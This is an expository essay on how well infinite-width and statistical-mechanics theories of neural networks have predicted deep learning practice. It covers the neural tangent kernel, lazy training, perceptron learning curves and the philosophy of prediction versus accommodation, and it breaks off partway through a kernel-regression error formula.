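# How well infinite-width and statistical-mechanics theory has predicted deep learning practice, and what it offers AI alignment

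## What do infinite-width and statistical-mechanics theories say about neural networks?

Infinite-width theory and the statistical mechanics of learning are mathematical theories of artificial neural networks, the programs behind modern image recognition and chatbots. Infinite-width theory studies what happens to a network as its layers get wider without limit. The statistical mechanics of learning describes the average behaviour of a network's many interacting weights, using methods from the branch of physics that derives the pressure of a gas from the motion of its molecules. Both rely on the fact that a system with an enormous number of parts is often easier to describe than one with a few dozen.

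Engineers have mostly built neural networks by trial and error. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) concede that theory plays little role in day-to-day practice, but they argue that a predictive science is emerging and should eventually give AI safety work rigorous foundations. A theory that could forecast what training will produce would help alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as their designers and users intend. How much to expect from infinite-width and statistical-mechanics theories depends on their record so far, and judging that record requires a few ideas from each.

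### Networks and training

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. It passes an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, through a series of layers made up of units. Each unit multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its own weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function φ to the sum. A common choice for φ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The width of a layer is the number of units in it, and the depth of the network is the number of layers. We write θ for the full list of weights and f(x; θ) for the network's output. In the largest models, θ has hundreds of billions of entries.

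Training requires a dataset of inputs x₁, x₂, … with desired outputs y₁, y₂, … and a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the desired ones. A simple loss is the squared error:

L(θ) = ½ Σₖ (f(xₖ; θ) − yₖ)²

Gradient descent starts from random weights θ₀ and repeats one update many times:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

The gradient ∇L points where the loss rises fastest, so each update steps the opposite way. The learning rate η sets the step size. Engineers mostly use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples. Learning rate, batch size and width are all hyperparameters, settings that someone chooses before training starts. The result that matters is the test error, the error on inputs that were not in the dataset.

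As Simon and colleagues point out, anyone with the code can record every weight and gradient during training. But billions of weights interact nonlinearly, so following them one by one explains very little.

### Wide networks before training

Consider a network with one hidden layer of n units and a single output:

f(x) = (1/√n) Σᵢ vᵢ φ(uᵢ · x)

Here uᵢ is the list of weights leading into unit i, and vᵢ is the weight leading from unit i to the output. Before training, each weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one. For a fixed input x, the sum then has n independent random terms with the same distribution. Their signs are random, so they mostly cancel, and the sum has a typical size of √n, or about 100 for a layer of 10,000 units. The factor 1/√n keeps the output's typical size from growing with n.

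The central limit theorem says that such a sum, divided by √n, approaches a Gaussian distribution as n grows, whatever the distribution of the individual terms, provided their variance is finite. The output of a very wide random network at x is therefore Gaussian. The same argument works for the outputs at any finite list of inputs taken together, which follow a joint Gaussian distribution. Mathematicians call a random function with this property a Gaussian process. Its mean here is zero, and one function fixes everything else about it:

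K(x, x′) = E[φ(u · x) φ(u · x′)]

This covariance, or kernel, is large when the inputs x and x′ tend to activate the same units, so a random wide network gives them similar outputs.

Radford Neal published this result for networks with one hidden layer in the mid-1990s. *Posterior Inference on Shallow Infinitely Wide Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) states that the output weights must be independent, with a common variance that shrinks in proportion to 1/width, and that φ must be bounded. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) extended the argument to deep networks by letting the layers become infinitely wide one after another, so that each layer's kernel follows from the kernel of the layer below. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018) also covers networks with more than one hidden layer.

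A Gaussian process is useful in practice because it allows exact Bayesian prediction. One can start with the distribution over functions that a random infinite network might compute, keep those consistent with the data, and calculate their average prediction with matrix algebra. This calculation does not include gradient descent, and theorists took another two decades to describe training in the infinite-width limit.

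### The neural tangent kernel

The route to training runs through a first-order Taylor expansion of the network around its initial weights:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f has one entry per weight, which measures how much the output at x would change if that weight changed slightly. The right-hand side is linear in the weights, but it can still depend on x in a complicated way.

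One step of gradient descent on the squared error changes the weights by −η Σₖ (f(xₖ) − yₖ) ∇f(xₖ). Putting this into the expansion gives the change in the output at any input x:

change in f(x) = −η Σₖ (f(xₖ) − yₖ) Θ(x, xₖ)

where

Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

The neural tangent kernel (NTK), Θ, measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another. Each training example xₖ moves the output at x in the direction that would correct the error at xₖ, scaled by Θ(x, xₖ).

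*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced this object. In a finite network, Θ depends on the random initial weights. The paper proved that as the layers widen, Θ converges to a function that depends only on the depth, φ and the variance of the initial weights, and that it stays fixed throughout training. An optimization problem that is hard to analyze in terms of the weights then becomes a linear differential equation for the function f, which can be solved exactly. The initial error can be split into the kernel's eigenfunctions, which are patterns that the kernel only rescales, each by a factor λᵢ. The error along pattern i decays as e^(−λᵢt), so the network fits patterns with larger λᵢ sooner. If every λᵢ is positive, the training loss goes to zero. The λᵢ therefore describe the network's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some solutions over others that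 fit the data equally well.

### Lazy training and feature learning

The kernel should stay nearly fixed during training because each weight moves less as n grows. In the one-hidden-layer network above, the derivative of the output with respect to vᵢ is φ(uᵢ · x)/√n, and the derivative with respect to uᵢ has the same factor of 1/√n, so a gradient step moves each weight by an amount of order 1/√n. In a network with 10,000 units, that is around a hundredth of the weight's starting size.

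The output changes far more than that. Each weight's change is multiplied by another factor of 1/√n on its way to the output, so it contributes about 1/n. The n contributions add up to a change of order one. They do not cancel as the random terms did at initialization, because gradient descent moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The network can therefore fit its data while each unit's response shifts by only about 1/√n. That shift vanishes in the limit, so the gradients and the kernel stay fixed. The second-order terms that the Taylor expansion leaves out sum to order 1/√n, so they vanish too.

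*Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (Bahri, Hanin and colleagues, 2023) works through this case and gives the general result that the gap between the real network and its linear approximation shrinks as 1/√n throughout training, as long as the learning rate stays below a critical value.

In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) called this behaviour lazy training, meaning that the weights follow nearly the same path throughout training as they would in the linearized model. They showed that it comes from the scale of the model's output rather than from width itself. If a smooth model's output is close to zero at the start and is multiplied by a large constant, a tiny movement of the weights is enough to correct the output, so training finishes before the gradients change much. For networks with one hidden layer of n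 units and a factor α(n) in front of the sum, they proved that training becomes lazy whenever n·α(n) grows without bound. The usual factor 1/√n meets that condition, but 1/n does not, because n·α(n) then stays at 1.

If the sum is multiplied by 1/n instead, the output at initialization has typical size √n/n, which shrinks to zero as n grows. The gradient for each weight is of order 1/n, so theorists raise the learning rate in proportion to n. Each weight then moves by an amount of order one, and so does each hidden unit's response. Each of the n units still contributes about 1/n to the change in the output, so the total change is again of order one. By the end of training, the hidden units respond to the same input quite differently from how they did at initialization. This is called the feature-learning, or rich, regime. Simon and colleagues note that researchers still dispute the exact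 definition of feature learning, though all agree that the hidden responses must at least change.

Simon and colleagues reproduced a small experiment from Chizat and colleagues that shows the contrast. They trained two networks, each with 200 hidden units, to imitate a target built from three ReLU units on two-dimensional inputs. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the weights grew and lined up with the target's three directions. With a multiplier of 30, the weights hardly moved, though the loss still fell.

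Yang and Hu (2020) proved in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* that a network's infinite-width limit either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but never both. The theorem covers fully connected networks of any depth and every scheme that scales initial weights and learning rates by powers of the width, provided that training neither diverges nor leaves the network's output unchanged. The proof assumes that the activation function is tanh or a smoothed ReLU and that the number of training steps does not grow with the width.

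The kernel limit can't account for the benefits of pretraining, which counts heavily against it as a description of modern practice. In pretraining, a language model learns general-purpose features from a large body of text, then applies them to new tasks. In the kernel limit, the features after pretraining are the same as the random ones before it, so pretraining gains nothing. Yang and Hu also found that the default scaling in common software puts infinitely wide networks in the kernel regime when the learning rate is small enough for stability. Real networks with this scaling do learn features because their width is finite, so how far a given network is from the kernel limit has to be measured. Yang and Hu then designed a scaling that keeps every layer learning, the maximal update parametrization or μP, which later became a practical tool.

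Lazy models are still useful as a worked example of how a model can fit its training data perfectly yet do well on new data. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) uses them to explain this in detail, and stresses that infinitely wide networks need not be lazy.

### Replacing the weights with averages

The calculations so far keep the dataset the same size while the network grows. An older tradition in physics lets both grow together. Its standard problem uses the perceptron, a single unit that outputs +1 or −1 depending on which side of a plane its input falls on. One perceptron with N weights, the teacher, labels random inputs, and another, the student, has to learn the teacher's rule from these labeled examples.

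Following the student's N weights individually is unnecessary. Scale both weight vectors to length √N and compute a single average, the overlap R = (w_student · w_teacher)/N, which is 1 when the two agree completely and 0 when they have nothing in common. As *Non-equilibrium physics* (2023) explains, the overlap measures how close the student has come to the teacher. Student and teacher disagree only on inputs that fall in the wedge between their two dividing planes. If the inputs have no preferred direction, the chance of that is the angle between the weight vectors divided by π:

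ε = (1/π) arccos R

So one number determines the student's error ε on new inputs, and we need to find how that number depends on the amount of data. *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* gives the student αN examples and lets N go to infinity with α fixed. We then pick a student at random from all those that label every example correctly, a procedure historically called zero-temperature Gibbs learning (*Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks*, 2025).

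Two competing effects determine that student's error. Students with a small error are rare, since the share of weight vectors with error near ε scales roughly as (πε)^N when ε is small. But they are more likely to fit the examples, because a student with error ε gets all αN of them right with probability (1 − ε)^(αN), or about e^(−αεN). Multiplying the two gives e^(N(ln πε − αε)). Because N is huge, almost all students that fit all the examples have an error close to the value of ε that maximizes the exponent. Setting the exponent's derivative to zero gives ε = 1/α, so doubling the data halves the error.

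This quick version averages the number of survivors over all possible datasets, which gives unusual datasets too much influence. Physicists correct this by averaging the logarithm of that number instead, usually with a more complicated technique called the replica method. The correction changes the constant but not the 1/α rate. *Neural Networks*, a physics review, reports the same rate for the perceptron learning algorithm, which finds one student by correcting mistakes.

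The statistical-mechanics answer describes a typical student, whereas classical learning theory more often bounds the error of the worst student consistent with the data. For the perceptron, *Statistical Physics of Feedforward Neural Networks* computes both the largest error possible for a student that fits its training data perfectly and the most probable error. The most probable error is closer to what an experimenter would see, but calculating it requires assumptions about where the data come from. Here the inputs are random and the teacher has a known form, and neither is true of photographs or text.

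According to Simon and colleagues, fixing the ratio of data to parameters also lets the theory describe how error depends on model size. The infinite-parameter limit with a fixed dataset cannot show this, because a model with infinitely many parameters can fit the dataset perfectly.

### Sharpness and the 2/η threshold

Suppose the network has a single weight w and the loss is L(w) = ½λw². The number λ is the second derivative, or curvature, and the gradient is λw. One step of gradient descent gives

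wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηλwₜ = (1 − ηλ)wₜ

and the distance to the minimum shrinks exactly when |1 − ηλ| < 1, which means λ < 2/η.

With a learning rate of 0.1, the threshold is 20. At λ = 15, each step multiplies w by −0.5, so the weight overshoots the minimum and lands half as far away on the other side. At λ = 25, the factor is −1.5, so the weight lands farther from the minimum with each swing. At exactly 20, it jumps between the same two points forever. *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation* (2022) states that, for quadratic losses in general, gradient descent either converges or diverges exponentially, except exactly at the threshold.

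With many weights, the second derivatives form a matrix called the Hessian. Each of its eigenvectors is a direction in weight space with its own curvature, and on a quadratic loss each direction behaves like the single weight above. Whether training is stable depends on the greatest of these curvatures, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian and is called the sharpness. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) uses this definition and describes how, when the sharpness rises above 2/η, the weights begin to oscillate with growing amplitude along the direction of greatest curvature.

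Under squared error, a linearized network's loss is exactly quadratic, and the nonzero eigenvalues of its Hessian are those of the NTK matrix on the training examples. This connects the threshold to the NTK. In linear theory, training therefore diverges if the learning rate is too large. The loss of a real network is only approximately quadratic, and its curvature changes as the weights move, so the threshold alone does not determine what happens once training crosses it.

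### Where the theories came from

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield showed that a network of mutually connected units could store memories much as a disordered magnet settles into one of many stable arrangements. Specialists in such magnets soon applied their methods to learning, and by the early 1990s they were calculating the typical error of perceptrons. Neal's Gaussian-process result came from Bayesian statistics a few years later. Simon and colleagues recount that the early infinite-width studies, up to about 2016, described networks only at initialization. Jacot and colleagues extended the limit to training in 2018, and in the same year several other groups worked out the 1/n scaling for networks with one hidden layer. By then engineers had been training large deep networks for most of a decade and had already observed much of what theorists could now derive.

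## What separates a prediction from an explanation made after the fact?

When theorists derive a result that engineers have already observed, the theory may be right, or the theorists may have adjusted their assumptions until they got the known answer. The published result can look the same either way, so judging the theory's record requires a way to tell the two cases apart.

A prediction is a claim derived before the evidence was known, or without using it, that the evidence could have contradicted. An after-the-fact explanation, or postdiction, is an account built to fit a phenomenon already observed. Philosophers call this accommodation, and they have argued since the nineteenth century about whether it supports a theory less than prediction does (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prediction versus Accommodation*, 2018).

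### Does the order of theory and evidence matter?

William Whewell thought that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result can't have done so by luck and must be true. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only the ignorant. In 1921 John Maynard Keynes suggested that Whewell's view is tempting because people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it. He thought that this other reason strengthens the hypothesis, and that a guess made without one gains no support from coming before the data.

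Some philosophers take the opposite extreme to Keynes and hold that evidence gives no support to a theory built to fit it. Ronald Giere argued that such evidence never had a chance of refuting the theory. Colin Howson answered with the example of an urn of black and white tickets. If we draw 1,000 tickets, putting each one back, and 300 are black, we conclude that about 30% of the tickets are black. The data support this hypothesis very well, even though we built it from them. The inference works because we already know how drawing from an urn behaves and only have to estimate one number.

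Patrick Maher used a thought experiment to argue that prediction counts for more than explanation after the fact. One person watches 99 coin flips, writes them down and guesses that the next will be heads. Another writes down the same 100 results before the first flip and gets the first 99 right. We would trust the second person's guess about the last flip far more. The chance of guessing 99 flips by luck is less than one in 10²⁹, so that person almost certainly has a method. Marc Lange changed the example so that the first 99 flips alternate perfectly between tails and heads. Now we trust both people about equally, because anyone can see the pattern. Lange's version suggests that prediction matters when it tells us something we can't learn from the theory and the data alone.

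John Worrall's account is the most useful one for neural networks. It focuses on free parameters, the numbers that a theory leaves open and that must be set from data. For example, the wave theory of light does not fix the wavelength of sodium light, but physicists can calculate it from the bright and dark fringes that the light makes after passing through two slits. The theory then fits the fringes, but on Worrall's account this alone is no reason to believe that light is a wave, because the fringes were only used to set the wavelength. If the same wavelength also gives the right pattern for a single slit, that pattern fully supports the theory. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, Worrall explicitly denies that it matters whether the theory or the evidence came first.

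### A numerical example

Keynes and Howson judge a theory by how well it matches the evidence and how plausible it was to begin with. A small calculation shows that this view still favors theories that make risky predictions.

Two theories describe how fast a network's error falls as the dataset grows. The speed is an exponent from 0.1 to 1.0 that experimenters can measure to one decimal place, so there are ten possible results. Theory A implies 0.5. To allow for measurement error, it assigns that result a 90% chance and splits the other 10% evenly among the remaining nine. Theory B has a free constant whose value it doesn't specify, so it assigns each of the ten results a 10% chance. Before the measurement, we think one of the two theories is right and consider them equally likely.

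To apply Bayes' rule, we multiply each theory's starting probability by the probability it gave to the actual result, then rescale so the two products add up to one. If the experimenters measure 0.5, A gets 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and B gets 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so A becomes 90% likely. If they measure 0.8, A gets about 0.006 and B still gets 0.05, so A drops to 10%.

B's supporters can set the constant to 0.5 after the measurement and claim a perfect fit. But they had to divide B's starting probability among its ten versions, so the version with 0.5 began at only 5%. Howson uses the same reasoning to argue that the apparent advantage of prediction comes from these unequal starting probabilities.

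The calculation does not include dates. If we apply it literally, a result we already know has a probability of one and can't change how confident we are in anything. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. Howson's solution is to calculate as if we did not yet know the result.

Dates still matter in practice, because outsiders can't see how theory A was developed. If its inventors tried ten sets of assumptions, each giving a different exponent, and published the set that gave 0.5, we should treat A much as we treat B. If they published before anyone had measured the exponent, they couldn't have chosen their assumptions to match it.

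B can still make a prediction if it implies that the constant is the same for every network, because fitting the constant to one network then determines its value for the next.

### Overfitting

Measurements contain errors, and a theory that matches them too closely also fits the errors. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation, or building a theory to fit data already known, is a bad method only when it fails to guard against this overfitting.

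In their example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, Penny builds a theory from the first part of a dataset and accurately predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers from the whole dataset. Statisticians can estimate how well each theory will predict new data by adjusting its constants to make the observed data as probable as possible, taking the logarithm of that probability, and subtracting the number of constants. By this score, a curve with six constants beats a curve with two only if it raises the logarithm by more than four. If we can calculate both scores, it doesn't matter that Penny predicted some of the data and Annie didn't. If we don't know what the theories are or how they were built, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit.

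Theories of deep learning usually fall between these cases. Readers can count the constants in a published formula, but they can rarely tell how many other assumptions the researchers tried first.

### The prime-number theory

In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) invented an absurd theory to show that a good fit can mean little. The theory covers two well-known puzzles. In double descent, test error falls, rises and then falls again as a model grows. In grokking, a network fits its training data perfectly early on but performs well on new data only much later.

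They rounded every weight in a network to the nearest whole number and counted the primes. Averaged over ten runs, the count closely tracked test performance in both cases, even though it did not use the test data's correct answers. They write that one could speculate that training favours prime weights because of hidden arithmetic symmetries in the data.

The real reason is that 0 and 1 are not prime. In the grokking experiment, most weights start near zero and grow later in training, around when test accuracy rises, so more of them round to 2, 3 or 5. In the double descent experiment, the larger models also have more weights to count.

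The primes can't be what matters. If we multiply all the weights leading into a ReLU unit by ten and divide all the weights leading out of it by ten, the network still gives the same output for every input, but the number of primes can change completely.

Jeffares and van der Schaar call this sort of account a narrow ad hoc hypothesis, and contrast it with broad explanatory theories that apply beyond the case that prompted them. They argue that we can't judge an explanation's value by how well it fits the data it was built on. Accuracy isn't enough either, since a full record of a network's weights and gradients is perfectly accurate but contains no general principle.

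They therefore want researchers to favour explanations that are likely to be useful in practice. They answer the objection that nobody can know in advance which explanations those will be by arguing that a noisy estimate is still better than a random one. That seems right for choosing research projects, but finished work needs separate tests for usefulness and truth, because an explanation can be true without being useful, and a useful rule can have a faulty derivation.

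### Preregistration

Jeffares and van der Schaar also recommend preregistration. As *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) describes it, researchers post a time-stamped record of their hypotheses, experimental design and planned analysis on a public platform before running any experiments. They then follow the plan as closely as possible and report any departures from it.

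Preregistration began with clinical trials and spread to psychology after many published findings failed to replicate. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, cites a 2015 project in which 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results but only 36% of the repeat studies did. Vaccaro also ran 2,430 versions of an experiment testing whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an arbitrary number influence an estimate. Depending on the model, the prompt and other details that researchers are free to choose, the models showed strong anchoring, none at all or the reverse effect.

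How researchers frame a question can matter as much. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, describe an earlier study of how widely people share social media posts. A model that predicted whether a post would get at least ten re-posts was almost 100% accurate, but one that predicted the number of re-posts explained only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish only the first. Hofman and colleagues propose that researchers register their plans before training a model and again before testing it.

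People often worry that preregistration would discourage accidental discoveries, and Vaccaro answers that researchers can still report them if they label them exploratory. It is harder to stop people from running the experiments first and registering afterwards. Vaccaro's template includes a history of pilot tests, but she admits that researchers can lie about it.

Machine learning researchers have experimented with pre-registration. PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2020) contains 23 papers, none with a title that mentions infinite width or statistical mechanics. In *The pre-registration workshop*, the announcement of a second workshop in 2021, Albanie, Henriques and colleagues argued that the field rewards researchers for beating benchmarks and for positive results, possibly at the expense of understanding. Pre-registration has not become standard,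 and *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues do not require it.

In deep learning theory, the nearest substitute for registering a prediction is publishing the derivation before anyone runs the experiment. But many theory papers present a derivation together with the experiments that confirm it, so the reader can't tell which came first. Later tests by other people are more convincing.

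### Six questions and five grades

These arguments suggest six questions to ask about any claimed success of the theory.

1. Which came first, the derivation or the evidence? A known fact can still support a theory whose assumptions were settled for other reasons. But a theorist who knows the answer can steer towards it without noticing.
2. Was the claim quantitative? "Large learning rates cause trouble" is hard to contradict, while "training diverges above a learning rate of 0.1" is easy to check.
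3. Did anyone fit constants to the data? Each fitted constant makes it easier for the theory to match whatever the experiment shows.
4. Did the claim hold outside the setting it was built in? Theorists often assume random inputs and simple networks.
5. Did anyone train networks differently because of it?
6. Would engineers have found it anyway? If they reached the same rule by trial and error at about the same time, the theory saved them little.

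The answers place each case in one of five grades.

| Grade | Requirement | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Changed practice | Engineers train differently because of the derivation, and had not already found the same rule themselves. | A theorist derives that one layer's learning rate should halve whenever the width doubles. Engineers who had used the same rate at every width adopt the rule and get better models. |
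| Predicted in advance | Theorists derive the claim before the evidence is known, or without using it, and experiments agree. | A theorist calculates that test error peaks at a batch size of 500. Years later someone finds the peak at 510, but engineers already use much larger batches and change nothing. |
| Explained afterwards, then predicted something new | Theorists account for a known phenomenon, then derive a further result that experiments confirm. | Engineers notice a spike in the loss after 100 steps. A theorist explains it and calculates that halving the initial weights will delay it until step 200, which is where it appears. |
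| Explained afterwards only | Theorists account for a known phenomenon, but nobody has confirmed anything further from the account. | Another theorist explains the same spike with a formula that has two constants, and sets them using the spike's height and timing. |
| Predicted wrongly | Experiments contradict the claim. | A theorist derives that doubling the dataset will halve the error on photographs, but the error falls by only a tenth. |

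The grades apply to claims about real networks. A theorem about infinitely wide networks remains true even if a network with 1,000 units per layer behaves differently. In that case, the claim that the theorem describes the smaller network fails. One theory can earn several grades, since it may predict one phenomenon correctly and get another badly wrong.

Changed practice ranks first because engineers who adopt a rule spend money on it and are likely to notice if it fails. But even a high grade doesn't prove that the derivation behind a claim is correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of scientific realism cite the discovery of Neptune as a successful prediction that relied on assumptions later found to be false.

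### In defence of explaining things afterwards

Physicists have often found a law before they could explain it. Kepler described the orbits of the planets decades before Newton derived them from gravity. Simon and colleagues group Kepler's laws with those of Boyle, Hooke and Ohm, and compare them with scaling laws, the empirical power laws that relate a model's loss to its size, data or compute. They also point out that steam engines came before thermodynamics, and that airplanes helped motivate aerodynamics, which then made it possible to design better aircraft. So a theory that arrives late can still become useful. The comparison is limited, though, because thermodynamics gained its standing from what physicists and engineers later did with it, and deep learning theory still has to prove useful in the same way.

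Some explanations of old facts also deserve more credit than others. Astronomers had long known that planets sometimes seem to reverse direction in the sky. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, explained this by adding smaller circles to the planets' orbits and adjusting them to fit. Copernicus needed no such addition to explain the reversals, because in his system they follow from the Earth's own motion as it periodically passes other planets.

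Ideally, an explanation also predicts something new. General relativity explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit, and philosophers such as Elie Zahar have argued that Einstein did not use this oddity to build the theory. The theory also implied that starlight passing the sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds, and two expeditions set out to measure this during the 1919 eclipse. Most of their results agreed with the prediction. The astronomers discarded one set from Brazil that did not, because they concluded that the sun's heat had damaged a mirror, and philosophers still disagree about whether they were right.

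## How well does the kernel limit predict real networks?

If a network of ordinary width behaves like an infinitely wide one, the neural tangent kernel should predict what it will learn. Suppose that the network's output starts at zero and that gradient descent takes tiny steps until the squared error vanishes. The linear differential equation for the network's output then has an exact solution:

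f(x) = Σⱼ Σₖ Θ(x, xⱼ) (Θ⁻¹)ⱼₖ yₖ

Here Θ⁻¹ is the inverse of the matrix of kernel values between pairs of training examples. This method, called kernel regression, predicts the output at x by combining the training labels, and examples similar to x under the kernel tend to count most. The formula doesn't contain the network's weights, so anyone who can compute the kernel can find an infinitely wide network's accuracy without training it, then compare that accuracy with a real network's.

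### Accuracy on photographs

In one of the first checks of the kernel limit, Jacot and colleagues trained fully connected networks with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units per layer on images of handwritten digits. The widest agreed well with the infinite-width kernel, according to *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel of Standard Finite-Width Convolutional Neural Network* (2020).

Photographs are harder to classify. Networks that classify them usually use convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in the image. The width of such a network is its number of filters, or channels, per layer. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, found an efficient way to compute the exact kernel for these networks. They compared the kernel with finite networks of 1,024 channels per layer on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour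 photographs in ten categories. To keep the comparison fair, they left out common training aids such as data augmentation (adding altered copies of the images). Some networks used pooling, which averages each channel over the whole image before the final layer.

| Layers | Network, no pooling | Kernel, no pooling | Network, pooling | Kernel, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.97% | 64.47% | 63.81% | 70.47% |
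| 4 | 60.20% | 65.52% | 80.93% | 75.93% |
| 6 | 64.11% | 66.03% | 83.75% | 76.73% |
| 11 | 69.48% | 65.90% | 82.92% | 77.43% |
| 21 | 75.57% | 64.09% | 83.30% | 77.08% |

The best kernel reached 77.43% accuracy, about ten points above the previous record for a fixed kernel, but the matching network reached 82.92%. The kernel correctly predicted that pooling helps at every depth, but it missed most of the benefit of depth. Without pooling, the network gained almost 16 points between 3 and 21 layers, while the kernel stayed between 64% and 66%. The kernel beat the network mostly at shallow depths, and the three-layer network without pooling never fit its training data.

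Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, tested which training choices make networks depart from their kernels. They began with small learning rates and no weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the conditions under which the two should agree in theory. Fully connected networks with 2,048 units per layer reached about 46% accuracy, well below the kernel's 58%. But the kernel's prediction is an average over random starting weights, and a single network's output keeps some noise from its own starting weights. When they averaged the outputs of 64 networks, accuracy rose to 58.1%, almost exactly the kernel's.

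Even under these conditions, convolutional networks with pooling were more accurate than their kernel, at 80.6% compared with 77.0%. Without pooling, the network reached only 60.7%, below the kernel's 66.8%. When Lee and colleagues added weight decay, used a larger learning rate and stopped training early, the same network reached 77.5%. These ordinary practices take the network out of the kernel regime.

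The kernel does better when data are scarce. *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (Arora, Salakhutdinov and colleagues, 2019) reports that the convolutional kernel beat ResNet-34, a popular 34-layer network, by 1 to 3 points when both had 10 to 640 training images.

The claim that a wide network performs like its kernel therefore gets the grade *predicted in advance* for fully connected networks with small learning rates, since the theorem dates from 2018 and Lee and colleagues ran their tests in 2020. For convolutional networks trained in the usual way, the grade is *predicted wrongly*.

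### Does the kernel stay fixed?

In the theory, the formula is simple because the kernel hardly changes during training. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, measured how much it changes in practice. They trained ResNet20, a 20-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. At various points during training, they copied the network, replaced the copy with its linear approximation at the current weights, and finished training with that. The linear copy has a fixed kernel, so its final accuracy shows how good the kernel was when the network was copied.

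The kernel changed rapidly at first and then at a steady rate. Within three or four passes through the training data, it outperformed the initial kernel by a factor of three. A linear copy made 15% to 45% of the way through training did as well as the full network.

Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, dispute the claim, which they attribute to several earlier papers, that the kernel stabilizes early in training. In their experiments it kept improving at a constant rate through most of training. Whether or not the kernel stabilizes early, the theory *predicted wrongly* that it would stay fixed in networks of practical size.

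### How much data the kernel needs

Vyas and colleagues argue that a comparison like this one, with its five-point gap, can reverse with the size of the dataset, so they measured how fast the test error falls as the dataset grows. If the test error is roughly c·m^(−β) for m training examples, a larger exponent β means the network makes better use of extra data.

In one experiment, a small convolutional network learned to tell dogs from horses in realistic computer-generated images. The experiment used the weight scaling for which the kernel limit is provably correct, and a learning rate below the critical value. Error fell as a power of the dataset size, with an exponent of 0.307 for the network, 0.213 for the infinite-width kernel and 0.185 for the kernel of the finite network at its starting weights. At these rates, halving the error takes about 10 times as much data for the network, 26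 times for the infinite-width kernel and 42 times for the finite-network kernel. The ratio of each kernel's error to the network's therefore grows with the dataset.

The result held up when Vyas and colleagues changed the network's width or learning rate. Networks with 16 and 1,024 channels had exponents of 0.276 and 0.279. A learning rate ten times lower gave 0.262, and one three times higher gave 0.333. But the network must match the kernel at infinite width, and the kernel has higher error, so extra width must eventually raise the network's error. With the training set fixed at 4,000 images, the network first improved as it got wider and then got worse, approaching the kernel's error. The effect was stronger in a second task, where they could train networks with up to 4,096 channels.

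The theorem needs the width to be much larger than the number of training examples. In practice the width is almost always much smaller, even in networks large enough to fit all their data.

These experiments all date from 2018 to 2022 and used small image classifiers rather than language models. Theorists have largely accepted their findings, and in 2026 Simon and colleagues concluded that the kernel limit is probably not the right infinite-width limit to study.

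### Corrections for finite width

One response is to keep the kernel limit and add corrections for finite width. The network's exact behaviour is then the infinite-width answer plus a term proportional to 1/n, where n is the width, plus smaller terms. These corrections are the main subject of the later lectures by Bahri and colleagues. Each layer adds random fluctuations with a variance of order 1/n, and these accumulate over L layers, so the size of the correction depends on the ratio L/n. With 10 layers of 1,000 units the ratio is 0.01, and the corrections should be small. With 100 layers of 100 units the ratio is 1, and the first few terms are unlikely to give an accurate answer.

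The simplest correction replaces the infinite-width kernel with the finite network's own starting kernel. In the dog and horse experiment, this moved the prediction in the wrong direction, because the finite kernel had the lowest exponent. More refined theories let the kernel change during training but assume that a higher-order counterpart, which controls how it changes, stays fixed. Vyas and colleagues found that this counterpart also changes significantly, and that including the higher-order terms at the starting weights was not enough to match the network. The corrections therefore also *predicted wrongly* how practical networks generalize, although the evidence comes from a few image tasks.

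### A formula for the kernel's error

The theory is far more accurate about kernel regression itself. Several groups have shown that, for a given target, the factors λᵢ by which the kernel rescales its eigenfunctions, or patterns, determine the average test error. Simon and his coauthors gave one version of the formula in 2023. For m training examples without noise, each pattern has a learnability

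Lᵢ = λᵢ / (λᵢ + κ)

which is 0 if the kernel learns nothing about the pattern and 1 if it learns the pattern perfectly. The number κ is the same for every pattern, and the condition that all the learnabilities add up to m fixes its value. If the target function contains an amount vᵢ of pattern i, the expected squared error is

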